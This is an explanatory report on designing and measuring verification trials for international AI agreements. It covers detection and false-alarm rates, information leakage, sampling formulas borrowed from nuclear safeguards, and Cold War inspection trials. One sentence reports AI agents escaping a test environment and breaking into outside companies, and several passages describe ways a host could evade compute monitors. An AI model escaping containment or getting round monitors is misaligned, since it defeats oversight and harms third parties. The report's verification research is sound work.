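# What an AI verification trial should measure to establish readiness

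## What a verification trial is and what it can measure

A verification trial tests the methods that one party to an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would use to check what another party does with its computers. It covers a limited number of machines, on terms both sides have accepted. It may be a pilot inspection, in which people visit a data center, or a test installation, in which sensors or recording devices run beside working AI chips for days or months. The trial produces measurements, such as how often the method detected a staged violation and how often it wrongly flagged an honest operator. Governments could use these measurements to decide whether the method is ready to support a treaty.

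### Why an agreement on AI would need checking

A state that limits its own AI development risks falling behind a rival that makes the same promise and breaks it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may therefore refuse limits when they cannot trust others to observe them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would gain from mutual restraint but each has a motive to defect. Reliable verification weakens that motive because a defector can expect the other side to find out. They cite as a precedent the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which the superpowers concluded after new ways of verifying missiles had made more agreements realistic. Scientific advisers to the United Nations (2025) concluded that external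 oversight remains necessary even where the law requires developers to submit their own reports.

International verification matters to the extent that more than one country can build the most advanced AI systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which nobody would need it. If export controls on chips and very strong security around American models preserved the United States' lead, the country could govern the most advanced development through domestic law, at least for a while.

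Verification involves two roles, host and verifier. The host opens its facility to checks. Technical papers usually call it the prover, because it tries to demonstrate its own compliance. The verifier does the checking, in person or through equipment it has installed. Under a treaty between two powers, each would be both host and verifier.

Much of what a verifier wants to know depends on whether chips are training a model or only running one. In training, many chips work through huge amounts of data. After each batch, they calculate how to adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce its errors, exchange those corrections (gradients) with one another, and repeat the process many thousands of times. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the chips turn a user's prompt into an answer. The same hardware does both, so an inspector cannot tell which is happening by counting chips.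 But the two leave different physical traces, because gradients are much larger than text. Scher and Thiergart therefore see promise in capping the data that can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips at a level that allows text answers but is too low for gradients.

All of this concerns declared compute, meaning chips that the host has reported and opened to checks. Undeclared compute is everything else, such as an unreported data center or a few thousand smuggled processors in a warehouse. Even perfect monitoring of declared chips is of little use if there is an undeclared cluster elsewhere. Checking declared chips is a measurement problem, but finding undeclared ones requires a search that relies on other means, including intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and records of chip sales. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips through their narrow supply chain is more reliable than hunting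 for secret buildings, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run across many modest sites.

Declared chips need two separate checks. Baker and colleagues ask whether the reported work happened as reported, and whether it accounts for everything those chips did. The second check is needed because a host could report its inference accurately and still train a model on the same chips without reporting it.

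### A trial tests a claim

A verification trial can only test a claim, meaning a precise statement by the host that could turn out to be false. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives three examples: that certain chips are doing inference and no training; that the model running on them is a specific one that has passed certain safety tests; and that a training run follows agreed code and data. The statement "the verification system works" has no definite meaning unless it specifies which claim the system verifies.

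Different claims call for different evidence. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove cryptographically that each answer came from it. This helps verify which model was used, but not whether other chips nearby were training a model. The choice of claim also determines what an agreement could permit. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checks that monitored chips run only inference, which would suit a general pause on training, from checks that a training run stays within agreed limits. The latter are arguably harder to build, but they would let some training continue.

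Once the parties have agreed on the claim, they have to specify the size of the violation, because the chance of detecting it depends on its size. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the host keeps full records of its work and gives the verifier only commitments, which are cryptographic fingerprints that bind the host to each record without revealing it. The verifier later examines a random sample of the records. Suppose each record has a 1% chance of being picked, and any falsified record that is picked exposes the host. The verifier would then have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching a host that falsified 300 records, but only about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of catching one that falsified 30.

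Which of those figures matters depends on what a cheat could achieve with 30 falsified records. Nuclear inspectors face the same question and set their goals by how much material a bomb would take. The counterpart for AI is a significant amount of compute, meaning the smallest quantity of hidden computation that would defeat the agreement's purpose. No agreed figure exists. As a working boundary, Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to the use of thousands of chips for several months.

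The last factor, the adversary's resources, changes the answer most. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) cites an earlier detector by Rahman and Tajdari that recognized training with 98% accuracy from the chips' own readings. Detection fell to 43% against one evasion that the detector had not learned from, a diluted form of lightweight training. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who heard only the higher one would be badly misinformed. Scher and Thiergart assume that the adversary is a well-resourced state, which could presumably search for such an evasion.

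### Six things to measure

Kimpson's own experiment illustrates several of the criteria. It used a single Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip, with a current sensor clamped to its power supply. Kimpson first recorded the chip doing permitted work, then fitted software to flag any five-second stretch of current that looked unlike those recordings. On the test day, the chip ran inference with bursts of training hidden in between.

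Detection probability is the chance that the system catches a violation of a stated size and kind within a stated time. Kimpson's monitor caught all 188 of the training episodes that counted, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant workloads or periods that the system flags as violations, or the number of false alarms per hour. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of compliant work. Time to result is the interval between the violation and the answer. The median delay from the first training step to the alarm was 3.0 seconds, but an alarm still has to be investigated. If the parties to a treaty then spend three weeks examining records and hearing the host's explanation, the time to result is three weeks.

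Leakage is information that the verifier gains beyond what the parties agreed, and it is naturally measured in bits. In the design with random records, the selected material goes into a secure evaluation environment that releases only a report in a format fixed beforehand. If the report is a single yes or no, each check can release at most one bit through it. If the format also includes a free-text field of 100 characters, at eight bits each, a rigged program could use that field to smuggle out 800 bits of the host's secrets in every check. A trial would also have to look for unintended paths (side channels), such as variations in the environment's response time.

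Burden includes staff hours for the host and inspectors, interrupted computing, and restrictions on what the host may run. When Kimpson left one kind of permitted work (the stage of inference at which a model reads its prompt) out of the recordings, the detector flagged every stretch of it. A host that introduces a new kind of permitted work would therefore have to admit the inspectors for another recording session or put up with continual alarms.

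Cost is the money spent on equipment, buildings and people. Rerunning 1% of the work of a 100,000-chip cluster would take roughly 1,000 comparable chips, under the simple assumption that the rerun is as efficient as the original. Both sides would also have to trust the building that houses those chips. Baker and colleagues list such trusted clusters among the things states still need to build.

### How the criteria pull against each other

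A detector like Kimpson's scores each stretch of current, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a stretch counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more training but also flags more honest work. To filter out isolated flukes, Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive stretches looked suspicious, which adds some delay. The delay mattered little in that experiment, since even a rule that required all five caught every episode. The choice would be harder if a host trained in shorter bursts or disguised them better.

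Examining more records and using finer sensors improves the odds of catching a violation, but also makes secrets more likely to leak. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political difficulty for some agreements. Cryptography may ease the tradeoff. As Lawfare explains, one party can run agreed code on its private data and give the other a result it can verify without seeing the data. This is not yet ready to replace other verification methods for large AI workloads, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies on repeated computation and physical monitoring until such proofs become viable.

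Some of the trade-offs are between technology and access. Scher and Thiergart observe that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that do not exist yet. This saves years of engineering but puts foreign inspectors inside the data center. Their cap on data traffic requires no access to the host's code, so it should leak little information, but it prevents the host from running any legitimate job that needs fast links between groups of chips.

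A trial therefore has to report all six figures for a single configuration. A detection rate from the sensitive setting and a false-alarm rate from the lenient setting describe two different systems that can't both be installed at once.

### Four outcomes, and how much a clean record proves

Each test of a claim ends in one of four ways.

| | Host violated the claim | Host complied |
|---|---|---|
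| **System raised an alarm** | Hit | False alarm |
| **System stayed silent** | Miss | Correct pass |

Detection probability is hits divided by the sum of hits and misses, so it uses only the left-hand column. The false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct passes, so it uses only the right-hand column. The miss rate is one minus the detection probability.

A single accuracy figure can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose a system with a detection probability of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% watches hosts for a total of 1,000 weeks, 10 of which contain a violation. It detects 9 of the violations and raises about 50 false alarms in the other 990 weeks. Its accuracy is 95%, but only 9 of its roughly 59 alarms, about 15%, are real. A disconnected sensor that never raises an alarm would be 99% accurate. The organizers of a staged trial decide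 how many violations to include, often a large share of the total, so the proportion of real alarms in the trial can't be used to predict the proportion under a treaty that most parties obey.

The other piece of arithmetic concerns perfect scores. Suppose a system catches every violation in *n* independent trials. Its true miss rate, *p*, need not be zero. The chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the usual 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

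(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 30 trials without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. After 300 without a miss, it could be as high as 1%. A single miss raises the upper limit to roughly 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so a team that wants to show a miss rate of at most 1% needs about 470 trials with one miss, instead of 300 with none.

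The rule applies equally to false alarms. Thirty weeks of honest work without a false alarm are compatible with a rate of 10% a week, or about five a year for each host. A small number of alarms also leaves wide uncertainty. Kimpson's experiment had one in 8.8 hours, which is compatible with a long-run rate as high as one every two hours. Pilots that stage hundreds of violations and then run honest work for an afternoon will measure their miss rate much more precisely than their false-alarm rate.

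For Kimpson's 188 detections the rule gives a miss rate of up to 1.6%, but only if the episodes were independent. All of them took place on one day, on one chip, with one small model, and hid training by alternating it with inference. If something about that day helped the detector, it could have affected all 188 results. The limit also describes an average over the violations the experimenter staged. A real cheat would choose the kind most likely to get through, and Kimpson did not test an operator who tunes the evasion against the detector. Repeating the same violation more times would not fill that gap, which is the reason to employ a red team, people whose job in a trial is to defeat the system.

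### Where things stand in December 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a joint request for the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior staff of Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. The signers wanted the option of a slowdown but did not call for one at that time. A week before the request, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as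 momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) backed the petition in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, which said it had more than 1,300 signers by August 4. In September, lawmakers behind state AI safety laws urged the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

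In September, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI, with the next exchange due in November, and on a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). "Super intelligence" is the White House's term for AI. In late November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work in practice.

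Verification technology is further along than the diplomacy, but still at an early stage. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that physical inspections could begin immediately but that the vast majority of other methods needed years of research. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-center computing could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, still found in November that the available mechanisms varied in maturity and needed more testing. So a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centers off, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it, as the blogger David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. Better tools would allow data centers to be switched back on for permitted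 work.

The community that builds those tools is small. About 40 people attended a workshop on verifying AI treaties that Naci Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* called the first of its kind. Over 100 researchers and engineers came to the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a broader meeting in May on trustworthy evidence about AI systems. Several pilots are under way. Amodo is assembling a system that recomputes samples of the work done on a rack of H200 chips, and it also hosts the chip that Kimpson's measurements come from. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded red team controls the test plan.

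In all of these, the hardware's owner takes part willingly. As far as public reporting shows, no state has yet inspected another state's AI data center, even as a rehearsal.

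## How nuclear safeguards set numerical detection goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites since 1962. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept its checks, called safeguards, on all their peaceful nuclear material. The objective of safeguards under the model agreement is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, usually to make a bomb. The agreement did not set figures for "timely" or "significant".

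Technical advisers worked on the numerical detection goals for several years and submitted them in 1977, as Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The goals covered the quantity of material that matters, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The advisers described them as provisional guidelines. When the IAEA explained its methods in the early 1980s, it acknowledged that physics alone could not determine the figures and that policy influenced the choice.

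### How much material counts

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA (2022) sets it at 8 kg for plutonium in its current glossary. For uranium, the agency counts only the uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The amount is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kg in uranium below that enrichment. These amounts are larger than the minimum needed for a chain reaction because they allow for losses in manufacturing.

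The IAEA took its 8 kg figure for plutonium from a 1967 United Nations report. Critics have long thought it too high. Cochran cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a state with modest technical skills could build a 20-kiloton bomb with 6 kg of plutonium, and a highly skilled state could do it with 3 kg. A one-kiloton bomb might take as little as 1 kg. The group proposed cutting the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

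According to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025), the US Department of Energy uses a threshold of 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the same figure. Member states would have to pay for the extra inspections, which makes any change politically charged. The IAEA's threshold began as a provisional estimate, but this has made it hard to lower, whatever its technical merits.

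### How soon is timely

The time limit is based on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 weeks for their compounds, and 1 to 3 months if they are in used reactor fuel. Low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months.

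Inspectors struggle to match the shortest of these times. The operator of a plant that handles powders and liquids has to stop production and clean out the equipment for a full inventory, and that alone often takes more than 7 to 10 days. In the early 1980s the IAEA aimed to detect a diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within two to three weeks, using partial inventories, seals and cameras to supplement full inventories. By 2005, Cochran reports, the goal was one month for such material outside used fuel, three months for material inside it, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), which are critical of the IAEA, still list the one-month goal.

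Cochran checked the 7-to-10-day estimate against the work at Los Alamos in 1945, when the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb were made in nine days or less. The estimate therefore seems realistic, and a one-month goal is too slow. But Cochran also considers 7 to 10 days too short to be useful, because in that time the IAEA's staff could hardly write their report, let alone give diplomats a chance to stop the program.

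The same applies to AI, where the counterpart of conversion time is the length of the hidden training run. Suppose a run takes 12 weeks and governments need four weeks to agree on a response. If inspectors detect the run in week 10, they meet the goal of catching it before it ends, but governments won't agree on a response until week 14, after the run has finished. The trial's target for time to result should therefore be eight weeks.

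### How sure is sure enough

In the early 1980s the IAEA aimed for a detection probability of 90 to 95% and a false-alarm probability below 5%. Its current glossary lists 90%, 50% and 20% as common detection probabilities and 1% as a typical false-alarm probability. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training course, explains where each detection level applies. Inspectors use 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 50% for uranium that would need further enrichment, and 20% for checking seals on that uranium. A 50% chance of missing a diversion is more tolerable for low-enriched uranium because a state that stole it would still have to enrich it or put it through a reactor, and inspectors might catch it then.

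The false-alarm limit is meant to keep down the number of discrepancies that inspectors have to investigate. The 5% applied only to calculating sample sizes. Inspectors would follow up any anomaly to rule out innocent causes, so the chance of wrongly accusing a state was far lower than 5%. An AI trial should likewise report both how often the equipment raises an alarm on honest work and how often such an alarm remains unexplained after investigation.

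The detection target is harder to justify, because its purpose is to deter. The IAEA admitted that it could not know how a state would perceive the risk, or how severely other states would punish cheating. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* borrows a condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating is not worthwhile if the probability of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose four times what it hoped to gain, any probability above 25% is enough. If it would lose only 5% more than the gain, the probability must exceed 95%. The right target therefore depends on the penalties in the treaty, which no technical trial can measure.

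The IAEA's percentages were also incomplete because they covered only the counting and measuring of material. The IAEA had no satisfactory way to quantify what cameras and seals added, so it could not calculate an overall detection probability for a plant that combined them with counting and measuring. Designers of AI verification who combine power sensors, network taps and guards will have the same difficulty unless a red team attacks the whole combination.

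### How many items to inspect

After the parties choose a significant quantity and a detection probability, they can calculate how many items to check. Suppose a facility declares *N* items, such as fuel assemblies, each containing the same amount of material. Let *D* be the smallest number of items a cheat would have to empty or replace with dummies to obtain one significant quantity. *D* equals the significant quantity divided by the amount of material in one item, rounded up. The inspectors choose *n* items at random and accept a probability *β* of missing every falsified item.

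Any particular falsified item has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample. If the *D* items escaped independently of one another, the chance that all of them escaped would be this number multiplied by itself *D* times. Setting that equal to *β* gives

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*D* = *β*

Taking the *D*th root of both sides and rearranging gives the IAEA's formula:

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

The result is rounded up. The approximation slightly overestimates the sample needed because it treats the escapes as independent, although each falsified item that avoids the sample leaves fewer unsampled places for the others. Krieger and Burr examine its accuracy in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. The difference from the exact calculation is small for the sizes that matter here.

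In Geist's example, a power station has 100 fuel assemblies, each with 5.2 kg of uranium-235. A cheat would need 15 of them to collect 75 kg. For a 50% chance of detection, inspectors have to check 100 × (1 − 0.5^(1/15)), or about 4.5 assemblies, which they round up to 5.

The formula works equally well for racks of AI chips. If each rack holds 72 chips and the parties regard 1,440 chips as significant, a cheat needs 20 racks to reach that number. If the parties want a detection probability of 90%, *β* is 0.1.

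| Racks in the fleet (*N*) | Racks a cheat needs (*D*) | Racks to inspect (*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 109 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 115 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1,088 |

When *D* is fairly large, *n* is close to (*N*/*D*) × ln(1/*β*), or 2.3 × *N*/*D* for a 90% detection probability. The sample size therefore depends on the ratio of the fleet to the number of racks used for cheating, and it hardly changes if both grow tenfold. If the fleet grows tenfold but a dangerous training run still takes 20 racks, inspectors need ten times the sample. This second case is the realistic one, because a training run doesn't need more racks when the owner buys chips for other purposes.

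Nuclear inspectors have met the same problem at large plants, where measurement uncertainty grows with the amount of material but the significant quantity stays at 8 kg. In the early 1980s the IAEA put the uncertainty at roughly 1%, which would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, at a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. An analysis from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, found that inspectors could miss the detection goals for slow diversion even at a plant handling 1,500 kg a year, unless the plant was designed with features to help them.

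The IAEA regarded its goals as guidelines and responded to measurement uncertainty by relaxing them at a few plants that processed low-enriched uranium, in some cases to five significant quantities. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded* revisits an opposing argument by Marvin Miller, who found in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its goals at large plutonium plants and thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by those goals. Miller's position is better for an AI trial. If the goal could be relaxed, a verifier that can inspect only 115 of 10,000 racks could declare 200 racks to be the significant amount and report success.

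The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize a falsified item whenever they check one. If they recognize it only half the time, they need about twice the sample, or 218 racks in the smallest fleet. Another assumption is that every item contains the same amount of material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines a cheat who empties the fullest containers in order to empty as few as possible. In a data center with several generations of chips, a cheat would use the newest racks and need fewer of them than a calculation based on the average rack would predict. Inspectors can correct for this by sampling each generation separately.

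Inspectors have several chances to catch a secret training run, because training occupies chips for weeks. Suppose the 20 racks train in secret for 12 weeks in a fleet of 10,000, and inspectors check a fresh random sample every week. Checking 96 racks a week gives them a 90% chance of catching the run before it ends. Using 10 racks for 24 weeks instead would not lower that chance, because the same number of rack-weeks would be exposed to inspection. But the chance of catching the 12-week run by week 8, in time for a response, is only about 79%. To raise that to 90%, inspectors would have to check 143 racks a week.

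### What a significant amount of compute would be

All these sample sizes are based on an invented figure of 1,440 chips. A real agreement would need a defensible figure, and there are at least three ways to define it.

One is a number of arithmetic operations in a single training run. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Operations are easy to convert into chips and time. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,440 chips working for 12 weeks perform about 4 × 10²⁴, a little under half the EU's threshold. Baker and colleagues' working boundary, thousands of chips for several months, is a rough version of the same measure.

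Another option is a share of the host's fleet, such as 2% of its declared chips. This is convenient for inspectors because it fixes the ratio of *N* to *D*, which keeps the sample at about 115 racks however large the fleet becomes. It is hard to defend on any other ground, because the largest companies would have the most room to cheat. For a host with 720,000 chips, 2% is 14,400 chips.

The third is the lead, in months, that hidden work would give the cheating side. This is closest to what governments worry about. A nuclear threshold is meant to stop a state from getting its first bomb, and the IAEA remarked that a single significant quantity would have hardly any political or military meaning in a state that already has nuclear weapons. The United States and China both already have advanced AI, so an agreement between them would be concerned with how far ahead one side could get rather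 than with preventing the equivalent of a first bomb. However, converting months of lead into a number of chips requires a forecast of AI progress, and the two sides may well disagree on it.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* does not set the figure. It leaves open whether defeating a slowdown would take several covert training runs, how large they would have to be, and how to treat inference and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. It also argues that total training operations and the share of computing spent on training are measures too coarse to enforce some of the rules states might want, such as a ban on using an approved model for cyber fraud. A few chips could break such a rule. If a single rack is enough, *D* is 1 and inspectors must check 9,000 of 10,000 racks for a 90% chance of finding it.

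Any fixed number of operations also becomes less protective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation required halves every year, a cheat who needs 20 racks today will need 10 next year and 5 the year after. In a fleet of 10,000 racks, the sample needed for a 90% detection probability then rises from 1,088 racks to 2,057 and then to 3,691. Faster chips further reduce the number of racks a cheat needs, since each new rack performs more operations than the one it replaces.

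An AI agreement would therefore have to lower its threshold regularly. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) contrasts the inspection rules for chemical weapons, which have largely held since 1997, with AI capabilities, which change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The history of the 8 kg figure suggests that governments will resist revisions that raise the cost of inspection. They might find it easier to agree at the start on a schedule for lowering the threshold, with a budget that rises to match. A trial can report its detection probability for several sizes of violation, so its results remain usable when the threshold falls.

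### Where chips differ from plutonium

An inspector can measure a container of plutonium to check that the declared material is there, but has no such test for racks of chips. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools and noted that many of those tools depend on measuring nuclear material. Nuclear plants, for example, submit itemized lists of their material, and data centers could do the same for their hardware. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists. The lists would provide *N*, the number of racks in the formula, and help to show whether chips had gone missing. But as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors have to judge whether a capability is dangerous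 rather than whether a substance is present.

A cheat can also choose how much to take from each item. The IAEA distinguishes items missing all or most of their material, items missing a substantial part, and items missing only a little. Inspectors use quick radiation checks for the first group and increasingly precise measurements for the others. In another of Geist's examples, inspectors faced with 200 items of about 5 kg each sample ten, using six quick checks, three more exact measurements and one laboratory analysis. A host could similarly devote 20 of its 1,000 racks entirely to hidden training or use 2% of the time on every rack. In the second case, every rack the inspectors choose is in violation, but a test that cannot distinguish 2% of hidden work from ordinary variation will pass them all.

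Hidden computing work is also easier to move than plutonium. The IAEA considers that a state might cover a shortage at one plant by borrowing material from another during an inspection, and it sometimes inspects several plants at once to prevent this. Software can move between racks over a cable, so a check of what each rack is doing at the moment of inspection would be easy to evade.

Uranium centrifuge plants are a closer comparison than stores of plutonium, because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The IAEA sends inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice, under procedures designed to protect the operator's technology. The inspectors take measurements and wipe surfaces to collect stray particles, whose composition can reveal past enrichment beyond the permitted level. Cochran quotes Miller's view that this particle sampling, introduced in 1995, dramatically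 improved confidence that inspectors would detect illicit production.

Chips leave no such dust, and the next job can overwrite the memory a training job used, so the evidence has to be recorded while the work is running. Nuclear fuel factories offer a partial precedent. Their operators file production data in a "mailbox" almost as soon as it is generated, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to compare the entries with what they find. A host is much like these operators if it commits to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will examine.

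Miller noted that the IAEA could not verify a centrifuge plant's enrichment capacity. An operator could understate that capacity, bring in unreported uranium after the inspectors' monthly visit, and enrich it with the undeclared capacity. A data center could hide training in the same way by understating the speed of its racks, even if it kept good records of its declared work. A trial therefore has to measure what the hardware can do as well as check what the host reports it did.

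## Two Cold War verification trials and what they measured

The sampling formula assumes that inspectors recognize a fake whenever they check one. In 1967 the United States ran an exercise that measured how often inspectors recognized fakes and counted the secrets they learned. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, after a long dispute over whether anyone could tell if the Soviet Union was keeping to a treaty limit.

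### Field Test 34

Project Cloud Gap began in 1963 as a joint program of the Department of Defense and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*, it was meant to test whether possible disarmament measures were technically feasible. It culminated in Field Test 34, held at four American weapons plants between June and October 1967.

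The United States had offered to move 60,000 kg of weapons-grade uranium-235 to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000 kg. Each country would obtain the uranium by destroying nuclear weapons while the other's inspectors monitored the destruction. The US government wanted to know whether monitoring it would convince inspectors, and what they would learn about American bomb design.

The final report, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), has since been declassified. The organizers used 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, divided into four identical batches. All but one of the 26 inspectors were serving military officers. They worked in teams of two or four and had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason to think otherwise. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons plants,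 watched every step and listed each classified fact it revealed.

The teams examined the weapons at four levels of access, each of which included nearly everything allowed at the level below.

| Level | What the inspectors could use | Fakes caught | Real weapons called fake | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside view, weight, dimensions | 3% | 15% | 34 |
| 2 | Open access doors, Geiger counters | 40% | 10% | 41 |
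| 3 | Cameras, neutron counters, gamma spectrometers | 53% | 8% | 60 |
| 4 | X-ray plates | 62% | 5% | 112 |

The last column covers the whole exercise, including plant tours and laboratory work, and counts some facts more than once.

At level 1, inspectors were more likely to call a weapon fake if it was real than if it was fake. The agency concluded that many of their calls were guesses. Overall, 48% of the calls were correct, whereas calling every weapon real would have been correct 56% of the time, because ten of the 18 weapons in each batch were real.

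X-rays raised the detection probability to 62%, though no team got a whole batch right. That figure also depends on which fakes the organizers chose to build. They designed one type to be recognizable from level 2, one from level 3 and one from level 4. They expected the fourth, a modified Hawk missile warhead, to pass at every level. A real cheat would have used only the Hawk design, so an average over all four types probably overstates what inspectors would have caught.

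### Two scores from the same inspections

The organizers scored detection and secrecy in the same inspections, so they could work out how much more information the host revealed for each improvement in detection. Scoring only detection would have favored X-rays, and scoring only secrecy would have favored level 1, where a host could have replaced almost every weapon with a fake.

Counting items was too crude for this, since a radar frequency and the design of a hydrogen bomb could each count as one item. The agency therefore asked weapons experts to rate how much the information from each level would be worth to a foreign country. Their average ratings were 8.6, 18.1, 27.4 and 97.2 for the four levels, and 445.2 for a hypothetical fifth level at which inspectors would watch the whole dismantling. The agency plotted these ratings against the share of correct calls, which rose from 53% to 67%,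 71%, 80% and 100%. These percentages differ slightly from the field results because they include laboratory staff who judged the same weapons on paper.

Along the resulting curve, each additional percentage point of correct calls meant giving up more and more information value: about 0.7 units between levels 1 and 2, 2.3 between levels 2 and 3, 8 between levels 3 and 4, and 17 beyond that. This pattern is visible only when the two scores are compared. The far end of the curve has the weakest support, because the fifth level existed only on paper and a few experts' extremely high ratings raised the average.

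A host can also improve the whole trade-off curve between catching fakes and exposing secrets. Of the 34 items exposed at the lowest level, 21 came from tours of the plants, where tools and empty containers revealed details of weapon parts. Only two came from looking at the weapons themselves. The agency estimated that a purpose-built facility with universal tools, masked weapon surfaces and blended uranium would cut the exposure at level 3 from 60 items to 5. Inspectors would still catch 53% of fakes if the masking did not make them harder to spot. X-rays would expose 59 items even in the new facility. An AI trial should likewise record whether a secret leaked through the measurement or through the building around it, because leaks through the building are often easier to fix.

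### Rigged laboratories and the wrong claim

Inspectors did worst in the laboratories, where they analyzed the recovered uranium and plutonium on the host's equipment. Technicians rigged instruments or swapped materials in 187 procedures, and inspectors caught seven, or about 4%. Most of those seven detections resulted from faulty equipment or human error. In one case, a technician remarked in front of the inspectors that someone had changed a part the night before. A final team of three professional scientists caught none of 12 deceptions. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory. A power sensor or log in a data center has the same weakness if the host's staff can alter it, so the red team in an AI trial should be free to tamper with anything the host controls.

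Staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission had doubted from the start that the test was worth doing. The Commission's memo *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), written a month after the fieldwork ended, explains that the government had already decided it would not matter whether the weapons were real, as long as the promised uranium arrived. The trial took 43 person-years, and much of that effort went into checking whether the weapons were real, which the proposed agreement did not require. Inspectors needed the laboratory work to confirm that the uranium was what had been promised.

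### A dispute over the size of explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, and some senators doubted that anyone could measure the size, or yield, of Soviet tests well enough. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives a detailed account of the dispute. Neither writer was neutral. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, and both blamed opponents of a complete test ban for misusing the technical arguments.

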